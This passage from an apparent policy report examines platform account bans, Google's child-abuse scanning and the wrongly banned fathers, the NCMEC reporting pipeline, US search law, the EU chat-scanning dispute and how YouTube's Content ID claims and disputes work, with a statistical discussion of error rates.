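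Preservation would let a platform hide a video from the public without destroying it. The platform would need to keep the original file, the upload time, the account and the description, because investigators must establish where a video came from. It could also compute an exact hash when it takes the video down, which could later show that nobody had altered the file. Courts and accredited investigators could apply for access.

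An archive of atrocity footage and the names of the people who filmed it would be risky to keep, because it would be very valuable to the governments they filmed. Strict access rules and a time limit would reduce the danger, but a platform would still have to decide which investigators to trust.

Data export would give banned users their photos, messages and contacts, but not their followers. The platform would have to leave out any material that is illegal to possess. An activist could use an exported copy to publish a video elsewhere or hand it to a court. But export can't help the many people in a war zone who have lost their phones or been killed.

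### Whether permanent bans protect victims

The journalist's case is a good argument for swift and permanent bans. Meta left up credible threats against her that 70,000 followers could see, and some of them joined in. The man who made the threats had ignored many warnings. After the ban he continued on other companies' platforms, but with a much smaller audience to turn against her.

The main failure in the journalist's case was slowness, though, and a platform can act quickly with a temporary measure. Removing the two posts and making the account read-only would have stopped new threats from that account on the first day, and a human reviewer could then have confirmed the permanent ban. The temporary measure wouldn't have been enough on its own, because the man threatening her would have kept his followers and his other accounts, and she would have had to wonder when he would be back.

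Deterrence also depends on telling people why they were banned, so that they can learn which behaviour to avoid. If Bickert is right that explanations prevent more repeat violations than quick restrictions do, a platform that bans people without explanation is using the weaker deterrent. This doesn't apply to professional offenders, who already know the rules and need to be stopped.

But a permanent ban hurts these offenders less than it hurts anyone else. A person who loses a 20-year-old account also loses photos and contacts they can't replace, while a spammer with a thousand new accounts can simply replace the one that was banned. The best reason to ban linked and replacement accounts is that it makes things harder for spammers, but it also closes the remaining accounts of anyone the platform has misjudged.

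Companies could extend a ban further by sharing information about violent accounts, as the Board proposed. This might have helped the journalist, whose harasser used several platforms. As with the signals companies already share about child exploitation, some warnings would be mistaken, so each company should check the threat for itself before acting.

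## Child-abuse scanning and the parents who lost their Google accounts

In February 2021, Google closed the accounts of two fathers who had each photographed his young son's infected genitals for a doctor. Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies them only by first name, as Mark in San Francisco and Cassio in Houston. The police cleared both men, but Google refused to give their accounts back. The same scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that flagged their photos has also led police to people who were abusing children, in one case because of a single picture.

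### From the photograph to the refused appeal

Mark's son had a swollen, painful penis. On a Friday night, Mark photographed it with his Android phone to track the swelling, and his wife called a nurse at their healthcare provider. The appointment the next morning was by video because of the pandemic, so the nurse asked for photos in advance. Mark's wife texted some close-ups from his phone to hers so she could upload them to the provider's messaging system. The doctor used the photos to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared it up.

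Mark's phone also automatically backed up his pictures to Google's servers. Google told Hill that it scans files only after an "affirmative action" by the user, but it counts a phone's backup as one. If Mark had known this, he could have turned off the backup first. The clinic was in the best position to warn him because it had asked for the photos. But Suzanne Haney, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' council on child abuse, said most doctors probably didn't know about the risk. She advised parents not to take such pictures even if a doctor asks, or at least to keep them out of the cloud and delete them immediately.

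The photos were new, so they matched nothing on a list of known abuse images. Google flagged them with a classifier it had developed in 2018 to find new ones. Google had also trained the classifier on harmless pictures so that it would ignore babies in the bath, but a close-up of a child's genitals looks much more like abuse material. Hill saw Mark's photos and thought the flag was understandable. The photos were innocent because a nurse had asked for them, but Google didn't know that.

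A Google employee would then have reviewed the pictures. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that the reviewers hadn't detected a rash or redness. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but the symptom that worried Mark was swelling, and the boy's doctor knew to look for it. Mark could have briefly explained this to the reviewers too. Instead, two days after he took the photos, Google notified him that it had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal.

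When Google's staff looked through the rest of the account, they found a video from six months earlier of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one morning. He and his wife could probably have explained the video if they had been able to watch it, but Google had locked him out.

Google's report reached the San Francisco police. Within a week of Mark taking the photos, an investigator, Nicholas Hillard, had obtained search warrants for his internet searches, location history, messages and stored files. Hillard concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked because both had depended on the banned Google account. Mark learned about the investigation only in December, when a letter from the police arrived.

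Mark had appealed to Google soon after the ban and described his son's infection. Google refused within days and gave no reason. After the police letter, Mark asked Hillard to tell Google that he was innocent, but Hillard said there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed again and enclosed the police report. Google refused again, although it now had the explanation its reviewers had lacked and the conclusion of an investigator with access to the whole account. Missing context can explain the ban much better than this second refusal.

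Cassio's troubles began a day after Mark's. A paediatrician had asked him for photos of his son's infection, his Android phone backed them up, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. A Houston detective called him in that autumn and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, which Google could have asked for in February. A customer support representative later told Cassio that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rules against using it to exploit children.

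EFF suggests that the timing may not be a coincidence, and that Google's software or human review may have been faulty that week. Two cases are too few to tell, but Google could have checked by looking for other medical photographs among that week's flags.

### What Mark and Cassio lost

| | Mark, San Francisco | Cassio, Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Email and contacts | More than a decade of both | A ten-year-old account that he used for work on a house purchase |
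| Photos and videos | His whole collection, including his son's first years | His collection, according to EFF |
| Telephone | His Google Fi number | No reported loss |
| Effects elsewhere | No security codes for signing in to other accounts | A suspicious mortgage broker, until his estate agent vouched for him |
| Police | An investigation he learned about ten months later | A call to come to the station |

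About 16 months after the ban, Google notified Mark that it was permanently deleting his account. He asked a lawyer about suing and decided it probably wasn't worth $7,000. The San Francisco police still had a copy of his files on a thumb drive, and a spokesman said the department was eager to help him get it. Google could have given him a similar copy without the pictures it considered illegal.

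Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, told Hill there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more of these", because few people would want to publicise such an accusation. Google closes hundreds of thousands of accounts over CSAM. For 270,000 closures, an error rate of one in 1,000 would affect 270 people, and one in 100 would affect 2,700. Google calls its false positive rate "incredibly low", but that isn't enough to work out how many closures are mistakes.

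### Google's reply and its current rules

Google told Hill that it stood by both decisions. Lilley acknowledged that parents had needed to take such photos during the pandemic, but neither man got his account back. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about child pornography crimes, agreed with the police that medical images like these weren't illegal. She speculated that Google found it easier to turn the fathers away than to decide what parents may properly photograph.

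Techdirt's *Horrifying* argues that the refusal was rational for a company in Google's position. If Google restores an account and the owner turns out to be an abuser, journalists and politicians will attack it, while most wrongly banned parents stay silent. Google therefore has a reason to ban too readily.

Two months after Hill's article, Jasper wrote that Google was working on more detailed reasons for suspensions and would let people support their appeals with documents from independent professionals or the police. This was sensible, but Mark had already sent a police report and lost. A rule on what happens when the police clear someone would be more useful. For example, Google could require staff to review the case again and, if they still disagree, explain why in writing.

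Google disabled the fathers' entire accounts, but its current rules allow lesser penalties. After finding CSAM, its staff may consider the surrounding content and other signals from the account, then show the user an educational warning or restrict only some products. Under these rules, a reviewer who was unsure about Mark's photos could have restricted only his photo storage.

It isn't clear how often reviewers make that choice. Google publishes the number of accounts "enforced", which counts disabled and restricted accounts together. Google allows two appeals, and the second can include new information, but Mark had already lost two.

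### The route from Google to the police

US companies send their reports to the CyberTipline of NCMEC, the US clearing house. Google's reports may identify the account holder and the child, and may include the pictures and other context. If the material suggests that someone is abusing a child in person, producing new images or trafficking a child, Google tries to send a supplementary report so that NCMEC can prioritize the case.

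NCMEC evaluates the reports and forwards them to police forces around the world. In 2021 it received 29.3 million reports and had 40 analysts to examine them. Each analyst would have had to examine about 2,000 a day, so they couldn't look at most of them. Fallon McNulty, who managed the CyberTipline, said that most reports concerned previously reported images and that her staff concentrated on possible new victims.

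This is a reasonable way to find children in danger, but it also gives priority to mistakes like Google's, because a medical photo that no one has seen before looks like evidence of a new victim. NCMEC said it alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021, and Hill found that Mark's and Cassio's sons were among them. The figure therefore counts alerts, including false ones, rather than rescued children.

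NCMEC's staff also add new abuse images to the hash database they share with companies. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photos from her iPhone because she feared Apple might flag her too.

Google reported Mark to the police through an established channel, but Hillard had no way to get Google to act on his conclusion. NCMEC already passes companies' reports to police, so it could also notify the company when police clear someone, and the company could reopen the case without waiting for an appeal. Police sometimes drop cases because they lack evidence, so the notices would need to distinguish those cases from ones in which police found the pictures innocent.

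### US law on reports and searches

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires companies to report CSAM once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. Techdirt notes that companies can face stiff penalties if they fail to report. Google and Meta scan by choice, though under heavy political pressure.

There is a constitutional reason to let companies choose whether to search users' files. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government ordered a company to search everyone's files, courts might treat the company as its agent and exclude the evidence. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC itself was a government body or agent, so the Fourth Amendment applied when its analyst opened a user's email.

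Police can usually repeat a search that a private person has already made, without a warrant, as long as they don't go further. This is simple when a Google employee has looked at a picture. Appeals courts have disagreed about what happens when only software has matched it to a known one:

- In United States v. Miller, in 2020, the Sixth Circuit allowed a detective to open two files that Google's software had matched to known abuse images. The judges reasoned that the match made it virtually certain what he would see.
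- In United States v. Wilson, in 2021, the Ninth Circuit ruled the other way. Google's software had matched four email attachments, and nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them before an agent did. Google's report had given only a general category for the images, so the agent learned much more by looking.
- In United States v. Maher, in 2024, the Second Circuit also rejected the idea that a match alone let police open a file without a warrant. It upheld the conviction anyway because the police had acted in good faith.

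The stricter approach gives an innocent person some protection against a bad entry on a hash list, because the police must convince a judge before they open the file. Having a company employee look first would be safer still. Google promises human review of all newly identified CSAM before it acts, but makes no such promise for matches with known images, which according to Jasper make up about 90% of the images it reports.

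None of these rulings would have helped Mark, because Google's staff had reviewed his pictures and the police had warrants to search his files. The Fourth Amendment also doesn't apply to a private company's decision to close an account, so Google didn't need anyone's permission to delete his files.

### What the scanning achieves

Google describes several cases in which its reports protected children. In one, it reported a single known abuse image. Police found that the account holder had much more such material, was abusing children in his or her care and was making them available to other abusers. Police rescued three children. They would not have caught this person as quickly if Google had required several strikes before reporting.

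Another report contained pictures of primary school children in a classroom, some of which Google had never seen before. The account holder appeared to have taken them. Police identified and protected two of the children. Hash matching would have missed the new pictures, so a platform that turned off its classifier would miss some of the children who most need help. The same classifier wrongly flagged the fathers' photographs.

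In a third case, a court convicted an account holder who had paid for videos of the abuse of dozens of boys, and police protected several dozen children. Google selected these examples, so they can't show what share of its reports help a child, but they are strong evidence that some do. Brooks (2026) writes in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that Google now translates reports into the local language in Thailand, where police identified 47 victims from 43 translated reports in 2026.

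#### Counting reports and closed accounts

Google has published the same total of about 270,000 closed accounts for two different periods. Jasper originally wrote that Google closed the accounts in the first half of 2022 and made more than a million reports to NCMEC. The Australian version of Jasper's post gives exact totals of 270,487 accounts and 1,044,277 reports, but for January 2020 to June 2022. Hill reports over 270,000 closures in 2021 alone.

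NCMEC's yearly lists show about 547,000 reports from Google in 2020 and 876,000 in 2021, which together already exceed the Australian version's total for a longer period. They also show about 2.2 million in 2022, so the original post is probably right that Google sent a million in six months. Hill's figure may be a separate total for the year before.

Google's transparency report lists 599,046 reports and 360,375 accounts closed or restricted in a later reporting period. Brooks counted about 53,000 reports in the 30 days before 10 August 2026, less than a third of the monthly rate in early 2022. The number of reports depends heavily on how a company groups its files, so this drop doesn't mean that Google found two-thirds less material. Google's software tagged roughly 50,000 files as probably AI-generated that month, about 6% of all the files it analysed. That implies some 830,000 files,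 or 16 per report, compared with about six per report in early 2022.

AI-generated images also make the work harder. NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports involving them in 2025. Searching for children who don't exist can take investigators' time away from helping real ones, so Google's tags are useful even though they don't settle whether an image is real.

### Why an irrelevant report may not be a false positive

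Police often can't use the reports they receive. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that 99,375 of them, about 48%, described nothing criminal under German law. In 2020, NCMEC sent 4,192 reports to the Irish police, who confirmed CSAM in 852, about 20%, and classed 471, about 11%, as false positives, according to police figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

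Most of the reports in the Irish figures were neither confirmed CSAM nor false positives, so it is wrong to present the share of irrelevant reports as the software's error rate, as opponents of scanning sometimes do. A report can be useless to the police because it lacks the information they need to find a suspect, or because it concerns something that is illegal in the United States but legal in the country that receives it.

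EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported. In 75% of them, people had shared the images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. The software may have recognised those images correctly, so even with better detection, platforms would still have to decide whether someone who shares a real abuse image in disgust should lose an account.

Even a count of genuine mistakes wouldn't give a false positive rate, which also depends on how many innocent files were scanned. According to EFF, LinkedIn reported 75 European accounts in the second half of 2021 because their files matched known CSAM, but its own manual review confirmed only 31. The other 44, or 59%, were wrongly flagged. But if LinkedIn had scanned, hypothetically, ten million innocent files, and each of those 44 accounts had one wrong match, the false positive rate would be only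 about one in 230,000.

Supporters and opponents of scanning both cite accuracy figures without making clear what they measure. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, wrote in 2022 that the scanners had accuracy rates "significantly above 90%", and that software for detecting grooming was 88% accurate before human review. EFF's reply treated the figure of more than 90% as the false positive rate, which would mean that the scanners flag nearly every innocent message. The 88% figure could be precision, meaning that 12 of every 100 flags are wrong, or it could mean that the software wrongly flags 12% of innocent messages, which would produce 120 million false flags for every billion innocent messages.

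### The dispute over private messages in Europe

An EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies need an exception to scan them for CSAM. A temporary exception from 2021 was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament was willing to extend it until August 2027 with a narrower scope, but couldn't agree with the Council, which represents the member states. On 26 March, Parliament voted 311 to 228 against an extension, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

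Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the day after the exception expired that they would keep scanning. In June, German federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, and Meister (2026) wrote in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the expiry hadn't changed this. The steady number of reports is poor evidence that Europe can do without scanning, since the largest companies hadn't stopped.

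In July, the EU restored the exception until April 2028. It lets companies scan messages for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Only the sender and the recipient can read messages encrypted this way.

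The new EU regulation, *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), has safeguards for people whom the software wrongly flags. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies must correct errors without delay and tell users whose accounts they block how to complain and go to court. They must also publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology on a standard form, starting on 1 February 2027 according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026).

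The human check would probably not have helped either father, since Google staff already reviewed its classifier's flags. The regulation covers messaging and email services, so it probably doesn't apply to photo backups, which is where Google got Mark's pictures. The right to complain and go to court would be more useful, at least to a parent in Cassio's position who had sent the photos by chat.

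#### The negotiations over a permanent law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that opponents call "Chat Control". The Commission and the Council want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants to replace it with compulsory searches of specific suspects, and insists that a judge approve them (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

The governments disagree on how far scanning should go. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 shows that at least nine countries wanted it to cover known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). In the cable, the Council presidency is reported as saying that Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images.

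In June, the negotiators provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's own device before encrypting it. Apple once planned to scan photos on users' devices for known abuse images but abandoned the plan after public protest.

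Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026 for what should be the final round. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules will stay in force until April 2028. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that lists abuse images, has urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" because children's safety is at risk (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). A Commission representative argued in the cable that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning widely across the EU. This is a good argument for a permanent law, but both sides' proposals would provide one.

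Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers asked the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, objects that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. He wants searches to require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and he wants messages between lawyers and clients to be protected. Negotiators have discussed both keeping voluntary scanning and adding broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, since the dispute is about which of the two to have.

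If companies could search only for known images, Google's software would not have flagged Mark's or Cassio's photographs, but it also couldn't have recognised the new pictures from the classroom. If companies could search only the accounts of people the police already suspected, millions of innocent people would keep their privacy. But the person whom police caught through a single known image might then have gone on abusing children, unless something else had made the police suspicious.

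## How YouTube's Content ID matches and claims videos

Like the software that finds known abuse images, Content ID compares each upload with a list of files. Record labels, film studios and other approved companies supply these files and decide in advance what happens to a video that matches. In 2025, 4,454 of these companies used the system, according to TorrentFreak, and they were responsible for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the platform. On average, each made about 560,000 claims.

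### Reference files and standing instructions

A rights holder gives YouTube a private reference file, such as a complete song or film. Content ID makes a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with other people's uploads. Many matches happen as soon as a video is uploaded, but EFF notes that an older video can also match when somebody adds a new reference or YouTube changes its algorithm. An uploader can therefore get a claim on a video years after posting it.

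The rights holder also leaves a standing instruction, which YouTube calls a match policy. It determines what the software does with a matching video:

- **Block:** nobody can watch the video.
- **Monetise:** YouTube runs advertisements on it and pays the claimant, who sometimes shares the revenue with the uploader.
- **Track:** the claimant gets the viewing statistics.

The instruction can vary by country. According to YouTube's *Best practices for references*, it can also depend on how much of the upload matches, how much of the reference appears in it, and whether the match is in the sound, the picture or both. For example, a film studio could block uploads that contain more than ten minutes of its film, take the revenue from shorter clips and have its own staff review the shortest ones.

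When the software finds a match, it usually makes the claim and carries out the instruction at once. In the second half of 2023, YouTube counted about 1,008 million automatic claims and 3.7 million that rights holders made by hand. Some short or doubtful matches instead become "potential claims", which lapse after 30 days unless the rights holder's staff confirm them.

### Recordings and melodies

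A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. One covers the composition, which a music publisher typically controls, and the other covers a particular recording, which typically belongs to a record label. Google's patent *Syndication including melody recognition and opt out* describes separate fingerprints for the composition and the recording.

The audio fingerprint identifies one recording. A live performance of the same song by the same band sounds different enough that its fingerprint doesn't match. The melody fingerprint identifies the tune in any performance. In the version the patent describes, the software picks out the dominant notes at regular intervals and records only the steps between them. "Frère Jacques" can begin with the notes C, D, E and C, which go up two semitones, up another two and down four. A singer who starts on G sings G, A, B and G, and the steps are the same.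 Changing the key or the instruments therefore makes little difference.

A patent doesn't prove that YouTube uses this exact design today. But YouTube has said that publishers can use Content ID to find their songs in cover versions as well as original recordings.

Matching melodies helps songwriters find covers, most of which they would otherwise miss. It also makes mistakes about ownership more harmful. A pianist may own their recording of a Beethoven sonata, but the sonata itself is in the public domain. If a company wrongly registers the tune as its own composition, the software can claim any pianist's performance of it.

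If the label's instruction is to monetise a video and the publisher's is to block it, YouTube follows the more restrictive instruction and blocks the video, according to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*.

### From a claim to a strike

A claim affects one video and usually doesn't affect the rest of the channel. A copyright strike penalizes the channel, and YouTube issues one only after a valid removal request, which is a legal demand to take a video down. According to EFF, an uploader who gets three strikes within 90 days loses the account, all its videos and the right to open new channels.

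An uploader can dispute a claim because they have a licence, because the software misidentified the material, or because an exception such as fair use applies. Fair use is a rule in US law that allows some unlicensed copying, for example in a critical review. The dispute then goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Deadline | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | The claimant releases or reinstates the claim |
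| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | The claimant releases the claim or sends a removal request |
| Scheduled removal, if the claimant chooses it | The uploader | 7 days | The uploader cancels the appeal or deletes the video to avoid a strike |
| Removal | YouTube checks that the request is valid | None given | YouTube removes the video and issues a strike |
| Counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video | YouTube checks the form, and the claimant decides whether to go to court | 10 business days | The video returns unless the claimant shows that it has started a legal case |

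If the claimant doesn't respond to a dispute or an appeal in time, the claim expires and the claimant can't reinstate it. This is a good rule because it keeps uploaders from waiting indefinitely for a response.

The claimant judges its own claim twice, first when the uploader disputes it and again if the uploader appeals. YouTube says in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that it doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine whether a copyright exception applies. It considers the appeal a more thorough review because a claimant that still wants the video down has to make a legal demand. The software also makes rejecting an appeal a little slower. According to YouTube's *Review and take action on claim issues*, a claimant's staff can reinstate all the disputed claims on a video with one click but have to reject appeals one at a time.

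An uploader normally risks a strike only after filing an appeal. A claimant may send a removal request earlier, even in reply to the first dispute, but YouTube says this is very rare. The uploader can cancel an appeal but not a dispute.

If both sides use all their time, the claimant's deadlines and the scheduled removal add up to about 58 days, plus however long the uploader takes to respond. That is a long wait for someone whose video is blocked, especially if it is about the news. Since September 2022, eligible uploaders have been able to skip the first stage for blocked videos and go straight to an appeal. This saves up to 30 days, but they risk a strike sooner.

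#### How far uploaders go

Few people get anywhere near the end of this process. YouTube followed the claims from the second half of 2023 through every stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that the uploader lost | 81,833 |
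| Removals after a lost appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter-notifications | 2,996 |

About 94% of the uploaders who lost a dispute didn't appeal. Among those who lost an appeal, 84% cancelled the appeal or deleted the video before YouTube removed it. Fewer than 1% of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit, which is fewer than 30 cases out of a billion claims.

Some of these people probably gave up because they realised they were wrong, but others may have been right and unwilling to risk their channel. In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion about how experts compare songs in copyright cases. The panel had played parts of the songs, and Content ID flagged the video. EFF recounts that the school's copyright experts were sure the video was lawful, but couldn't find out whether the school would lose its channel if they went through the whole dispute process and lost.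 They decided not to challenge the claims until they had an answer, which they never got. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

If copyright lawyers can't tell what might happen to them if they dispute a claim, most uploaders probably can't either. YouTube could partly fix this by showing uploaders, before each step of a dispute, whether that step can lead to a strike and how many strikes their channel already has.

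### Where the advertising money goes

If both the uploader and the claimant want to earn money from a disputed video, YouTube keeps running advertisements and holds the revenue separately until the dispute ends. Rosenstein (2016) announced in *Improving Content ID for creators* that this arrangement was available to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, through which creators earn advertising income.

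If an uploader disputes a Content ID claim within five days, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the first day of the claim. If the uploader waits longer, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the day of the dispute, and earlier revenue goes to the claimant. An uploader who loses the dispute and doesn't appeal within five days also loses the money held so far, according to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*.

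If a video earns $50 a day and its owner is on holiday when a claim arrives, the owner might not dispute it for ten days. A claimant who then admits the mistake has already received about $500. The loss is larger for a new video, which may earn most of its money in its first week.

Rosenstein's reason for the deadline was that uploaders file the vast majority of disputes within five days. This suggests the deadline works for most people, but YouTube could instead hold the money for the full 30 days it gives claimants to respond. Rights holders would get paid a few weeks later, which seems a minor delay for companies that receive this revenue continuously.

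### Why the dispute figures aren't error rates

In 2025, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of YouTube's 2.5 billion Content ID claims (0.51%), and 67.42% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour. That makes about 8.7 million successful disputes, or roughly one for every 290 claims.

Uploaders disputed 0.51% of Content ID claims in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many claims were wrong, because some people may not dispute wrong claims. YouTube describes disputes as rare and says the process provides "real recourse", though it doesn't quite say that only 0.51% of claims are wrong. Out of every million claims, uploaders disputed about 5,100 and won about 3,500. Those numbers would be the same whether only those 3,500 claims were wrong, an error rate of 0.35%, or 100,000 were wrong and 96,500 of the people affected did nothing, an error rate of 10%.

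An innocent uploader may have good reasons not to dispute a claim. If the claimant only tracks the video, or the uploader never meant to earn money from it, the claim has very little effect on them. Other uploaders remove the claim by muting the song or cutting out the claimed part. YouTube counts these claims as unchallenged, even if the uploader had the right to use the music. Others don't dispute because they are afraid of strikes or don't understand the process.

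EFF made a similar objection when YouTube published its first report, which covered the first half of 2021. Uploaders had disputed fewer than 1% of 772 million claims and won 60% of the disputes. EFF argued that YouTube is "the only game in town", so users can't show their dissatisfaction by leaving.

The 67% covers only the claims that people chose to dispute, so it isn't an error rate for all claims either.

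A successful dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days, and its figures don't separate the two. The 12.8 million disputes average about 2,900 a year for each company that used the system, and the largest labels must receive far more. A company might well let a dispute over a few cents of revenue lapse without looking at it.

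A lost dispute doesn't prove that the claim was right, because the company that made the claim is also the one that rejected the dispute. In 2025, 75% of uploaders who went on to appeal won. Uploaders with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all rejected disputes were justified. But it does show that claimants often give up their claims when the next step would be a legal demand.

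#### Automatic and manual claims

YouTube also compares how often uploaders dispute the claims its software makes and those that rights holders make by hand. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automatic claims and 0.97% of the manual ones. A year later, the rates were 0.54% and 1.13%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

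The software may make fewer mistakes than people do, but this comparison can't show whether people would do worse on the same videos, because they handle harder cases. Rights holders make manual claims on videos that the software missed, and YouTube says the software sometimes misses a video because the copyrighted work appears only briefly. Uploaders are also most likely to have a good fair use argument when the excerpt is brief.

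### Correct matches and wrong owners

A claim is justified only if the upload contains the same material as the reference file, the claimant has exclusive rights to that material in the viewer's country, and the uploader has neither a licence nor a legal exception. Content ID can test only whether the material is the same. It relies on the claimant's data for ownership and leaves the uploader to raise licences and exceptions in a dispute. EFF points out that even an uploader who has paid for the right to use a song can receive a claim for using it.

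A news channel once gave YouTube a reference file that contained NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then correctly recognised the same footage in videos from other news channels, creators and NASA itself, and claimed those videos. In a similar example from YouTube, a talk show plays a clip from a guest's new film. If the show's owner submits the whole episode as a reference, Content ID may claim the filmmaker's own upload of the film.

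The same thing can happen with a melody. In *How To Resolve YouTube Copyright Claim For Public Domain Nursery Rhyme Melody*, TunePocket, which supplies music for videos, describes a claim on a tune it believed nobody owned. It disputed the claim on that ground and got it removed. This is only TunePocket's account, but the mistake is easy to understand because many companies sell their own recordings of nursery rhymes, and a single wrong entry under "composition" is enough to turn a right to one recording into a claim on the tune.

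Sometimes the match itself is doubtful. EFF reports that one rights holder claimed less than a second of a ten-hour white noise video, which had five other bad matches. White noise has no melody or rhythm, so one stretch sounds much like another. Content ID may have confused similar sounds, as image software does with plain pictures, although the claimants could also have used the same stock sound in their recordings.

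#### Why a few bad files cause many claims

Bad reference files probably cause more than their share of claims, because many people use material that nobody owns. In a hypothetical library of 1,000 reference files, 990 are correct and match 100 videos each, producing 99,000 justified claims. The other ten contain popular public-domain material and match 2,000 videos each, producing 20,000 wrong claims. About 17% of all claims are then wrong, even though only 1% of the files are bad.

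YouTube tries to keep out reference files containing material that the submitter doesn't exclusively own. It says companies applying for Content ID must provide evidence of the material they hold exclusive rights to. Its rules forbid references that contain public-domain footage, freely licensed works, karaoke recordings or sound effects. A person must review matches with "royalty free" production music, which a company may license to thousands of film and game makers, before any claim is made. But YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* makes the rights holder responsible for avoiding incorrect claims, and evidence that a label owns a large catalogue doesn't show that it owns everything in the files it submits later.

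YouTube also has a team that uses software and manual review to look for suspicious reference files. The team asks the rights holder to cut out the problematic part, withdraw the file or request another check. If the rights holder doesn't reply, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it, including claims that nobody disputed. This is much better than waiting for each uploader to object, as Meta in effect did with the Colombian cartoon.

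When a claimant accepts a dispute, it can release only that claim, or it can also exclude the matching part of the reference file from future matches. If it releases only the claim, the software can go on claiming the same material in other people's videos. YouTube could make more use of disputes by requiring a check of any reference segment over which the claimant has lost several ownership disputes. YouTube would only have to decide whether the claimant can still show that it owns the material, not who the owner is.

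### An audit with test videos

Researchers can test Content ID's accuracy by uploading videos for which they already know the right answer, whereas dispute figures can't show how many claims are wrong. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune?* with several thousand videos containing different types of copyrighted works. They kept the videos private, so the test didn't make any infringing material public.

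A 2025 abstract reports a 45% rate of over-enforcement (videos Content ID flagged when it shouldn't have) and a 45% rate of under-enforcement (videos it should have flagged but didn't). The researchers found the matching technology advanced and attributed the errors to the arrangements around it. They said the wrong flags came mainly from copyright trolls, who make money by claiming rights they don't have or overstating the ones they do. Content ID also failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection. A work can be in the public domain in one country and still protected in another, so a claim that is right in the second may be wrong in the first.

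The 45% is probably a false positive rate, meaning the share of test videos with free music that Content ID wrongly claimed. The share of all YouTube claims that are wrong also depends on what people upload, and it can be much lower. For example, if people uploaded a million videos with music, 990,000 might use protected recordings without permission and 10,000 might use music that is free for anyone. At the audit's rates, Content ID would correctly claim 55% of the first group, or 544,500 videos, and wrongly claim 45% of the second, or 4,500. More than 99% of the claims would be right, but someone who uploads only free music would get a claim on almost half of their videos.

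The mix in this example is invented, but it shows how YouTube's figures and the audit's can both be accurate. The system may work well for most claims but very badly for people who perform classical music or use old recordings.

The under-enforcement rate is harder to interpret because a rights holder's staff can't play a private video that the software sends them as a potential claim. Some of the videos that Content ID seemed to miss might have been claimed if they had been public. Even so, a miss rate anywhere near 45% would mean that many musicians lose income from copies of their work. The researchers found that major labels used Content ID more effectively than independent ones, and attributed the difference mainly to YouTube's rules about who gets access.

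### Payments and videos that stay online

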